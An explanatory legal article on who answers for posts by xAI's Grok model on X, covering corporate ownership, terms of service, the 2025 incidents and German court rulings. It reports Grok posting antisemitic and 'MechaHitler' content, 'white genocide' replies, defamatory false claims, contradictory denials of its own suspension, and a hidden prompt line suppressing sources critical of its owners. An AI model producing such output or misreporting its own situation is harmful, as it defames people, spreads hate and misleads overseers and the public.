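# Who answers for an AI model that posts on another company's social platform

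## The companies, the account and the legal roles

Grok is a conversational AI model from the American company xAI. It has an account, @grok, on the social platform X (formerly Twitter), and any user can ask it a question by mentioning @grok in a post. A typical exchange takes three posts. For example, one user posts a photograph and claims that it shows a riot in Paris, a second replies, "@grok is this true?", and @grok answers in the same thread, where every reader can see it.

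Suppose the answer is false and names an innocent man as one of the rioters. The model cannot pay him damages, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Several companies were involved in the answer. X Corp., or an Irish company if the user lives in Europe, runs the platform that carries all three posts. xAI trained the model that composed the answer and set its safeguards. SpaceX, the rocket company, owns both businesses, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. The user also contributed the three words that prompted the answer. Which of them has to answer for the post depends on the law in question and on whose post one takes it to be. The companies' own documents are less helpful on this than one might expect.

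### Ways to reach Grok

The @grok account is only one way in. The audience for the output and the contract behind it both vary with the route.

| Route | Who sees the output | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| The @grok account | Anyone who can see the thread | X's |
| The chat inside X | The user, unless they share it | X's |
| The "Edit image with Grok" button on pictures in X | The user, and the public if the user posts the result | X's |
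| The Grok app | The user, unless they share it | xAI's |
| The grok.com website | The user, unless they share it | xAI's |

xAI (2025) drew the line in the last column itself, in a set of answers for consumers dated 12 May 2025. The app and the website come under xAI's terms; anyone who uses Grok on X does so under X's terms of service and X's privacy policy. xAI also sells access to businesses, whose own software can then send requests to the model, so a third firm could in principle run a Grok-based account of its own.

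On its help page, X describes Grok as "an enhancement of X's functions" that runs on xAI's language model. X explains there how to open the chat from an icon in the navigation bar and mentions that some other features, such as recommendations, also run on Grok. The page does not mention the @grok account. The phrase "Grok on X" is therefore ambiguous. When a company promises that Grok on X will no longer do something, the promise may cover the private chat, the public account, the image button, or all of them. The difference mattered during the wave of sexualised image edits in December 2025 and January 2026.

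### Who owns what, and since when

xAI and X began as separate firms with the same man in charge: Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and founded xAI in 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, as Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, recalls. The exact dates are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator. xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the parent of X Corp., with effect from 28 March 2025. SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp., and X along with it, with effect from 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract for the second deal, bears the date 31 January.

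In both deals, the company that changed hands was a holding company. The operating companies under it, which make contracts with users and appear as defendants in court, continued to exist. X.AI LLC, a Nevada company, continued to develop Grok. X still operated through the two companies named in its developer agreement, X Corp. of Bastrop, Texas, and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC) of Dublin. XIUC deals with customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and X Corp. deals with customers everywhere else.

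SpaceX then went public in June 2026. In its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, dated 5 June, the company expected the offer to close around 11 June and planned to list on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX. Musk held 84.3% of the votes at that date. SpaceX calculated that he would keep about 83.6% after the offering, enough to choose the whole board.

The developer's name has changed more often than its ownership. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported the first change on 7 July 2026. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that Musk announced on 4 October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, because President Trump had called for a shift towards the term "Super Intelligence". The developer's consumer terms now name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, as the contracting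 party.

The clause that introduces this company does not mention X.AI LLC, so it is unclear whether the company is X.AI LLC under a new name or a different one. The difference could matter to anyone who holds a judgment against X.AI LLC. A company that changes its name remains the same legal person, and an order against it stays valid. If a different company has taken over the business, the holder of the order may first have to show that it binds the successor. The rulings and investigations over Grok mostly concern events from before the renaming and refer to xAI or X.AI, so the older name remains the useful one.

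### "A separate company from X Corp."

For a long time xAI's contracts described it as independent of X. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in the version that applied from 14 February to 7 April 2025, state that "xAI is a separate company from X Corp". This was true in every sense when that version took effect, but xAI had owned X for ten days by the time it ceased to apply.

xAI kept the sentence after the merger, repeating it in the consumer answers of 12 May 2025 and in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) as revised on 9 June. That revision apparently stayed in force until early November, since the web-monitoring firm Visualping recorded a replacement on 5 November in *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*. The sentence was still in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 10 April 2026, when both companies had belonged to SpaceX for two months. It is no longer in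 the passage introducing the company in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October. The developer therefore dropped it from there between April and late October 2026, perhaps in the revision that introduced the new name, which ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms, dates to 12 October.

Neither the sentence nor its disappearance has much legal significance. A company is separate because a state has registered it as such, and it remains separate until someone merges or dissolves it, whatever it writes on its website. The sentence is evidence of how xAI wanted its users to see the relationship, and the October terms are still fairly consistent with the old ones on that point. SpaceXSI continues to list X beside Google and Apple as a "third-party service" through which people may log in, and to exclude Grok on X from its terms.

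Grok and X have become less separate in one respect. Until April 2026, a person who logged in to Grok with an X account could opt in to bringing over their X profile, posts and chat history. Under the October terms, the person agrees that SpaceXSI may bring these over, "subject to disclosures".

### Who is responsible for outputs, according to the companies

Both firms put the responsibility on the user, and the developer's wording has become stronger. In its February 2025 terms, xAI made users responsible for "Content", which covered both what they typed and what Grok returned. By April 2026 xAI had added that users "accept liability" for it. In October SpaceXSI added, "We are not responsible for User Content or Agentic Actions". An agentic action is something Grok does on a user's behalf, such as sending a message or changing a file. Users also promise to indemnify the company and its affiliates,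 which have included X Corp since March 2025, against claims arising from their use of outputs.

xAI's terms do not cover the answer that @grok posted about the riot, because they exclude Grok on X. The user who asked the question therefore has no agreement with xAI about that answer. xAI's standard disclaimer, that outputs do not represent its views, is in the same terms and so does not apply either. In effect, xAI's protections cover the app and the website but leave the most public version of Grok to another company's terms.

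In May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a clause in X's terms that makes users responsible for content they create or use, including "any inputs, prompts, outputs, and/or information obtained or created through the Services". X revised its terms effective 9 October, and its summary of the changes, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), describes users as responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

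Taken literally, the May clause would make the person who typed "is this true?" responsible for whatever @grok wrote next. That seems to go too far, because that person did not write the answer, did not publish it from their own account and cannot correct it. The larger problem is that a contract binds only the people who enter into it. The man whom @grok wrongly called a rioter may never have used X. Even if he has an account, he did not prompt the answer, and a promise by the person who did cannot take away his claim. Regulators are not parties to the contract. The clauses can allocate costs between the company and its user, but they cannot determine who answers to an injured outsider or to the state.

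X's terms do help xAI in one way. For users outside Europe, X sends disputes to courts in Texas, and it bars class actions where the law allows. The revised terms name corporate affiliates that these provisions also protect. SpaceXAI is among them, according to a ConductAtlas summary that a language model wrote and no person checked. If the summary is right, an American user who sues the developer over a reply by @grok may face the limits in X's contract, even though the developer did not make that contract.

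### Three roles and four questions

Three roles are involved whenever a model posts on a social platform. The host is the company that runs the platform. The developer trains the model and sets its safeguards. The account operator runs the account the model posts from, and may be the host, the developer or a third company that has bought access to the model.

For @grok, the host is X Corp. or XIUC, depending on where the user lives, and the developer is xAI. The account operator is harder to identify. @grok can be seen as a feature of X for which xAI supplies the model. xAI wrote in February 2025 that "X has a version of Grok", and users deal only with X when they use it. X's phrase about an enhancement of its functions also supports this view, but only weakly, because X wrote it about the private chat. @grok can also be seen as xAI's own account, much like a newspaper's account on X, even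 though xAI and X belong to the same group. This view is supported by the fact that the account bears the name of xAI's product and that xAI decides how the model behaves.

The choice affects the legal result. On the first view, the answer about the riot is X's own statement, and X can hardly argue that it only stored what someone else wrote. On the second, xAI is in the position of an author, and X's position is roughly the same as it would be for any other account.

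With the roles in hand, one can put the same four questions to every case:

- Who moderates the account, in the sense of deciding which of its posts may appear and which must come down?
- Who can suspend it?
- Who must disclose what, and to whom?
- Who answers for the output, whether by paying damages or a fine or by obeying an order?

With a human user, the host can both remove a post and prevent the next one, but with a model, the developer can also step in. The host can delete the model's post or lock its account. The developer can prevent similar posts by retraining the model, adding a filter or rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. It can also switch off the replies and leave the account in place. Neither company can do the other's part without its cooperation, unless the two have arranged to share access.

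Disclosure includes labeling a post as machine-generated, explaining what happened after something goes wrong, and giving regulators the risk reports they require. The companies' terms cover only labels. SpaceXSI reserves the right to mark outputs as AI-generated or to have users do so, but again only for its own service, not for X. All other disclosure duties come from statutes, which define the responsible companies in different ways.

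### Why it matters which company is named

The distinction arguably makes little practical difference, since Musk controls the whole group and can presumably get both businesses to act at the same time. SpaceX also presents the group to investors as one enterprise. It restated its past accounts to include xAI and X, on the grounds that the deals took place between companies under common control. In its June prospectus, it treated "our AI products and X platform" together as a single risk of fines and forced changes to the business.

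English law has held since *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897 that a company is a person distinct from its owner, even an owner who holds practically all the shares, and other legal systems have similar rules. Judges sometimes look behind a company to the people or firms that control it, but they treat this as an exception and generally require proof of some abuse. Some statutes also look beyond the individual company, for instance by tying the size of a fine to the turnover of a whole group. Ordinarily, a duty falls on the company that fits the definition in the law, a fine falls on the company that broke the duty, and an order binds the company named in it.

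If the man in the riot example wins an order against xAI alone, xAI must stop its model from repeating the accusation, but X does not have to take down the existing post. An order against XIUC alone would get the post removed but would not require xAI to change the model that wrote it. He may therefore want to sue both companies, which requires a court with jurisdiction over both xAI, a Nevada company, and XIUC, an Irish one. If he has an order against only one of them, their common owner makes it more likely that the other will comply voluntarily, but he cannot use the order to force it to.

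His trouble is an instance of what philosophers and political scientists call the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many people contribute to a decision in many different ways, it is hard to say that any one of them is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), adding that people readily blame the computer and that software makers claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The terms quoted above fit her point about software makers rather well, since SpaceXSI owns "all rights, title, and interest" in the service and the user accepts liability for its output.

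In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examine AI that reaches the public through a chain of firms, each of which supplies and controls only its own part. They describe an "accountability horizon", a point in the chain beyond which a participant can no longer see who else is involved or what they are doing. They also warn that firms can use contracts to push responsibility along the chain, and that chains which cross borders are harder for any one regulator to reach.

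The chain of companies behind @grok is comparatively short and has had one owner since 2025, so the companies themselves can probably see who does what, but outsiders still can't. The man whom @grok called a rioter sees a post, an account name and a platform. He cannot tell from these which company operates the account, and he has to choose a defendant before any court will order the companies to tell him.

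## The 2025 incidents: who deleted posts, suspended the account and explained

The companies' documents do not settle who runs @grok, but how the companies respond when something goes wrong is also evidence. Grok's answers caused scandals in February, May and July 2025, and X suspended the account in August. xAI gave nearly all of the explanations. X, as a company, apparently gave none, even for suspending the account.

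### February and May: two edits to the system prompt

xAI released its Grok 3 model in February 2025, and within days users caught it protecting its owner. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes how they did it. They asked who spread the most misinformation, looked at the model's "thought process", and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee, recently of OpenAI, who had changed the system prompt without asking anyone. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his assurance that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it. It is unclear how long the instruction had been in place.

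Babuschkin thought the incident showed that the system worked, because users could read the instruction. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, was more critical. In a post that appears in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, he asked, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?"

X seems to have had no part in the fix. The instruction governed how Grok 3 searched for sources, and the press reported no @grok posts that had to be deleted. The two companies were also still separate, as xAI bought X about five weeks later.

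The next unauthorised edit, on 14 May, changed Grok's public replies. For several hours, people who asked @grok about a baseball player's salary or the new name of HBO Max got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reports that neither X nor xAI immediately answered questions that evening. Late the following day, xAI posted a statement saying that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed the company's review process and made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May.

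The replies stopped within hours, and many then disappeared. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* attributes the deletions to "someone". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that X apparently removed them. xAI explained the edit to the prompt, but neither it nor X explained the deletions.

In the same week @grok also posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The account later blamed a programming error. The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was the cause.

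### July: sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

Over the weekend of 5 July, xAI added lines to Grok's system prompt, which it had already begun to publish. The new lines included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported users' complaints on the morning of 8 July, so readers of the published prompt had noticed the change within days.

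A second change had already taken effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. During the next day, @grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described round-ups and camps.

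xAI later said that the update had been active for 16 hours. That puts its end at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. in New York, which fits the account's posts. At around 6 p.m. Eastern time, Czopek records, @grok disowned the earlier posts as an error. About an hour later it posted that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" and that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

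xAI then took the account's replies offline. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that users could still talk to Grok in private that evening. The company also removed the line about political incorrectness the same day, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports.

Sources differ on who deleted the posts. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk's Grok chatbot* (2025) attributes the promise to remove them to xAI. Butler's law journal note, *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, says X was taking them down. Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) attributes the removal to Grok itself. All three may describe the same deletions. The press reports do not show whether xAI deleted the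 posts through the account or X removed them as the platform.

The apology also came from @grok, late on Friday 11 July, but was written in the first person plural. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes it to the xAI team. This is some evidence that xAI operates the account, or can at least post from it, since a company does not normally apologise through someone else's account.

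In its statement, xAI blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the model's input. It called this "deprecated code", old code that should have been out of use, and said the fault was independent of the language model. The software developer Willison (2025) reprinted the more technical part, in which xAI said it had traced the behaviour to particular lines of instructions. It had done this by running ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see whether the fault goes away. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". In a thread that was already hateful, the model followed these lines by being hateful too. Presumably the old code was adding the lines to Grok's instructions, which would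 reconcile the two parts of the explanation.

Musk's own explanations do not fit so well. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, hours after the apology had ruled out the language model as the cause, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". These differences affect who should answer for the posts. Users share the blame if they provoked the posts, but if the cause was old code or bad training data, the blame stays with whoever maintained the code or trained the model. Nobody outside the group could check which explanation was right.

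### August: X suspends @grok

On Monday 11 August, @grok's page showed X's standard suspension notice, which referred to violations of X's rules. Greater Kashmir's *Elon Musk's X suspends Grok, crypto community reacts with memes* (2025) found no other official reason. Al Bawaba's *Elon Musk Grok chatbot faces brief suspension drama on X* reported that the suspension lasted "a short period", and X does not seem to have published when it began or ended. The account returned without its verification mark and with an offensive video pinned to its timeline.

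Users then asked @grok what had happened, and the answers contradicted each other:

- X had suspended the account over "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* reproduces this reply.
- The suspension followed a post accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, with citations to the International Court of Justice and Amnesty International. In one variant, which NDTV quotes, someone had flagged such posts under X's rules on hateful conduct.
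- There had been a technical bug, or users had reported wrong answers. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) lists both.
- There had been no suspension. "I'm fully operational and unsuspended on X," ran the reply in The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Its Own Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again*.

Musk dismissed all of this, writing that the suspension "was just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why ...". Al Bawaba reports that he also blamed miscommunication between the teams at X and xAI. X's press team did not immediately respond to The Hill, and xAI responded to The Daily Beast only by pointing to Musk's post.

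Musk was probably right that Grok had no information about why it was suspended. A language model can report the reason for a suspension only if somebody supplies it or the model finds it somewhere, and Grok's contradictory explanations suggest that neither had happened. The hateful-conduct explanation is therefore weak evidence, even though it is the only one that names a rule. Musk's account is also incomplete, because he did not say whether a person or an automated system had made the error, or which rule it had misapplied. X gave the public no way to tell whether it had restored an account that deserved a suspension or published a false notice about its sister company.

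Many people understandably took the account's answers seriously, because xAI had used @grok for its formal apology a month earlier. The account carries both the company's official statements and the model's guesses under the same name and picture. In July, even journalists had trouble telling them apart. Brussels Signal attributed the post about removing inappropriate content to xAI, but Czopek attributes it to Grok.

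### What xAI published afterwards

xAI made its main promises after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to respond to incidents around the clock.

For a time, the first promise put xAI ahead of most of its rivals. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, a November 2025 assessment by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, credits xAI with regularly releasing its prompts, including the one for the @grok bot. Of the seven other developers compared, only Anthropic published its prompts.

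The July incident had already shown, however, that xAI's published prompts were incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, compared xAI's explanation with the published files and found that the line about offending the politically correct had never been in them. Outsiders were arguing over the published "politically incorrect" line while xAI was tracing the damage to instructions they could not see. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand and suggested automating it. xAI did publish some corrections in mid-July, including one that told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

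xAI's GitHub page showed in September 2026 that the prompts had last been changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects on the page that same September. The public copy was probably out of date, since xAI had changed Grok's instructions at least four times in the first half of July 2025 and is unlikely to have left them unchanged for the ten months after November. In 2026, Willison no longer counted xAI among the laboratories that publish the prompts of their chat systems, and described Anthropic as the only major one that does.

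Even a current copy of the prompt would reveal only part of what shapes the model's answers. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* points out that the flagrant abuses so far came from quick edits to the prompt, because retraining a model takes weeks or months. A company willing to wait that long could train the model to sway opinion, and the published prompt would not show it.

The promised review of changes is harder to assess from outside. In May xAI blamed someone who had evaded review. In July it cited an update and old code, and seems to have accused nobody of acting without permission. So either the July change passed the new checks, or the checks did not cover that part of the system. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), dated 21 July, fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives asked which checks xAI had introduced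 after May and whether its tests had given any warning before the updates went out. They addressed the letter to Musk as chief executive of xAI and did not ask X how it had moderated the account.

### Turkey goes to the host, and Poland names both

On 9 July 2025, a criminal court in Ankara ordered about 50 posts by @grok blocked because, according to the authorities, they insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Such insults are a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the minister responsible for communications threatened to ban Grok entirely if necessary and said the authorities would discuss the matter with X, but did not mention talks with xAI.

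X largely complied with the court order, removing some of the posts and making others inaccessible in Turkey, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. The same article reports a broader order, from September 2025, against the entire account. The authorities also sent this order to internet providers, but a provider can generally block only the whole of X, not a single account, so in practice only X could carry it out. X had not done so by 12 September, and Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* indicates that it still had not in August 2026. The order would not have affected the private chat in X, bianet notes, because it concerned only the account.

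Poland complained about vulgar remarks that @grok made about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians. On the same day as the Ankara ruling, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that he asked the Commission to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

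The press disagreed about whom he was reporting. Reuters wrote that Poland would report xAI, while Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, wrote that he was seeking a fine against X. Tar (2025), in *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*, named both companies, writing that the question was whether Grok, "developed by Elon Musk's xAI and deployed on platform X", broke the Act. The choice of law suggests he was reporting X, because the Act regulates platforms. The Commission evidently saw it the same way, because it named X when it opened a formal investigation in January 2026, after the image edits had made the matter more urgent.

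The Ankara court went to X, which could remove the posts, and the American lawmakers went to xAI, which could answer questions about testing.

### Can X moderate its own affiliate?

X has an obvious reason to be lenient with @grok, because suspending the account removes a feature that X promotes and embarrasses the man who controls both companies. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that the company is responsible for Grok's output on X because it provides both the tool that generates the content and the means of publishing it. This arrangement also leaves no independent firm between the model and its audience.

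The July incident gives the worry some support. The account praised Hitler for much of the day, and the American lawmakers counted over 100 uses of one antisemitic trope within an hour. X could have suspended the account at any point, but apparently it was xAI that finally took it offline. People outside X can only guess whether it would have acted faster against someone else's bot, because they can't compare how it handled reports about @grok and reports about other accounts.

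Impartial moderation requires a host to enforce its rules against a sister company, give reasons, and treat similar accounts alike when it reverses a decision. X did suspend its sister company's account in August, which may suggest impartiality. But it restored the account quickly, and the only verdict came from the owner of both companies, who joked about it.

The Turkish orders allow a rough comparison. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) mentions that the X account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed opposition candidate for president, became inaccessible in Turkey in May 2025 after a court order. The @grok account stayed accessible for at least eleven months after a similar order. X may have had legal grounds for treating the two accounts differently, and one pair of cases cannot establish favouritism, but the difference is what one would expect if X protected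 its affiliate.

Comparing repairs before and after the merger gives no sign that it made xAI any faster, although supporters of common ownership argue that one person who controls both businesses can quickly get the prompt fixed and the posts deleted. The repairs after the merger were fairly quick, taking a few hours in May and less than a day in July. But the decisive step each time was a change to Grok's instructions or the code around them, which xAI could have made whoever owned X. xAI had also reversed the February edit promptly, before the merger. The comparison is imperfect because Musk already controlled both companies in February. In August, if Al Bawaba's account of Musk's explanation is right, the two teams' failure to communicate caused the problem.

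Common ownership can plausibly help with work that needs both companies, such as clearing up hundreds of posts while engineers look for the fault. It may also tempt the host to wait for those engineers. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but by its own timings the faulty update stayed live until mid-afternoon. An unrelated host would have had less reason not to suspend the account during those hours.

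## The Hamburg ruling: whose statement is a post by @grok?

On 6 August 2025, @grok answered a German user with a list of five organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state money. One was Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, listed with the note "High share from federal funds; politically active" (translated). Campact is in fact funded by private donations, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*. It asked the Hamburg Regional Court for an injunction. The court had to decide whose statement the post was, and on 23 September it granted the injunction against xAI.

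### From the post to the ban

German lawyers cite the order as LG Hamburg (2025), where LG stands for *Landgericht* (regional court). The court gave its reasons in nine short paragraphs.

The court first addressed jurisdiction, since xAI is an American company. It reasoned that the post was meant for readers in Germany because it was in German, appeared under another German post, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court did not rely on the general availability of X and Grok in Germany. The reasoning would therefore not obviously cover an English reply about a German person, even if many Germans read it.

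The court then found that an average reader would take the post as a factual claim that Campact receives money from the state. The judges did not check this against the association's accounts. German law generally requires a company that spreads a damaging factual claim to support it, and xAI offered no support when it had the chance to comment. Campact's denial was therefore enough for the court to treat the claim as false for the purposes of the proceedings. Such a false claim violates the association's right of personality, which protects the reputation of organisations as well as people.

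It made no difference to the court that an AI had written the post. The judges saw no reason to think that users of X discount @grok's statements because they come from a machine. They expected users to give its posts special factual weight, because Grok's self-description presents its statements as based on facts. The judges cited no evidence about readers, and some users had surely learned to be sceptical by then. But people who ask "@grok is this true?" presumably expect a usable answer, and a company that advertises its product as accurate would struggle to argue that nobody believes it.

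The court wrote that xAI had to answer for the AI's statements "as operator of the account", and had in any event made them its own (*zu eigen gemacht*) by presenting them there. Courts developed this second ground for cases involving other people's content. If a website presents someone else's words in a way that makes readers think it endorses them, it is liable as if it had written them. The words "in any event" suggest that the judges thought operating the account might be enough by itself, and added the second ground to be safe.

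The order forbids xAI to make or spread the claim, or to have others do so. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention if the court cannot collect the fine. The post was still online when the court ruled, seven weeks after it appeared. German courts usually read a ban on a continuing infringement as including a duty to end it. If xAI does operate the account, it can delete the post without X's help.

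### How much a preliminary order settles

The court made this order in summary proceedings without an oral hearing because the infringement was continuing and Campact had acted quickly. It set the amount in dispute at €10,000, which is used to calculate fees and is not an award. Campact did not seek damages, which would generally have required it to prove that xAI was at fault. An injunction does not require proof of fault, so the order gives little guidance on whether xAI would owe money to, for example, an association that lost donors over such a post.

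X was not a defendant, although heise's report opens by describing the injunction as one against the operator of the X.com platform, before naming xAI. The court held the defendant liable as operator of the *account*, and Hogan Lovells identify that defendant as xAI.

This is the most direct answer so far to the question of who runs @grok, and it agrees with the apology xAI posted from the account in July. It is still not very strong evidence, because the court gave no facts to support the finding and mentioned no dispute about it. A company that argued that @grok is merely a feature of X might have obtained a different finding, or at least a reasoned one.

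There is no sign that a higher court has examined the order. heise reported at the time that xAI could still challenge it and that the main proceedings were pending, which may only have meant that they had not yet taken place. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an entry of 11 March in a database of AI incidents, is probably a late report of the September order rather than news of a later judgment. Its AI-written summary gives the same facts, with no new date or case number. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, an overview of the case, lists no other decision.

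Under German procedure, the defendant can object to such an order, which leads to a hearing, or ask the court to make the claimant bring a full action. If it does neither, the order can remain in force for a long time without being tested. Obeying may well have been cheaper for xAI than litigating, since the ban concerned one claim about one association. When heise asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, Grok correctly answered that they do not.

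### Google's AI Overview

Eight months later a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), examined the attribution of AI text in far more detail. A publishing house with twelve imprints, together with one of its companies, had sued Google over text in AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then reinforced this by describing the publisher as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The AI had apparently confused it with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, had nothing to do with the claimants.

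German law distinguishes two kinds of liability here, as *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains for English readers. A direct interferer causes the infringement itself and is liable from the start. An indirect interferer only contributes to it. A search engine that shows links is an indirect interferer, and has to act only once someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. A company becomes a direct interferer if it adopts the content as its own. To decide this, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, asks whether a reasonable average user would see the company as having recognisably taken responsibility for the content, and it tells courts to be cautious about assuming so.

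Google denied this. It argued that the overview linked to its sources, so users could see that the information came from elsewhere, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court rejected this argument because the overview answered the query with a "yes", arranged the material under its own headings, advised readers what to do and, above all, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had also introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges added that being able to check a claim does not excuse the company that made it, just as the article inside a newspaper does not excuse a false headline on the front page. They also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every overview against the links.

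The court also gave two reasons why the lenient rules for search engines should not apply. First, people need search results to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without an AI summary of them. Second, a search engine can't easily verify what strangers have written, whereas Google can check its own summary against the pages behind it. For the same reasons, Google could not rely on the EU's hosting exemption, which shields companies that merely store other people's content.

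A further argument, which applies at least as strongly to @grok, is that the publisher would often have had nobody to sue if Google were liable only for obvious infringements. It could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages, because they had never made the false claim. Similarly, Campact could hardly have sued the broadcaster behind the news programme *Tagesschau*, which @grok named among its sources. If the claim originates with the model, only a company can be held liable for it.

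Google changed the text during the dispute, but the court still granted an injunction because Google had not given a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. The publishers lost on two minor points. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* quotes Google's view that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and reports that the company planned to appeal.

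Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in another case about AI Overview. A perfume brand had complained that the overviews recommended cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court treated the overviews as a search format, not as Google's own commercial communication, partly because a link supported each statement. The law firm considers the two rulings compatible, and this seems right. The Berlin claim arose under trademark law, where the question is whether a company uses a brand to sell its own goods, and the overviews had largely kept to the content of the search results. The Campact post is much closer to the Munich facts. It made a false claim in its own words and gave its sources as "Tagesschau, Bundestag reports", which is too vague to check.

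### Can a company adopt a post that nobody read?

Presumably nobody at xAI saw the post about Campact before it appeared, since software composed it within moments of a stranger's request. To adopt a statement, in the ordinary sense, a person must know of it and stand behind it, and it must be someone else's. An automatic reply meets neither condition. The Hamburg court did not discuss this difficulty, and its single sentence on adoption is hard to reconcile with the caution that the Federal Court of Justice recommends.

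Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) develops the objection for search engines. AI answers depend on the model, the prompt and outside sources, and no one at the company has approved them. The law firm argues that if the company had to answer for all of them as its own statements, its liability could grow enormously and it would have a reason to moderate too strictly. For example, @grok could refuse to discuss any named person or organisation, which would protect people like the man in the riot example but would also make it useless for checking claims about politicians.

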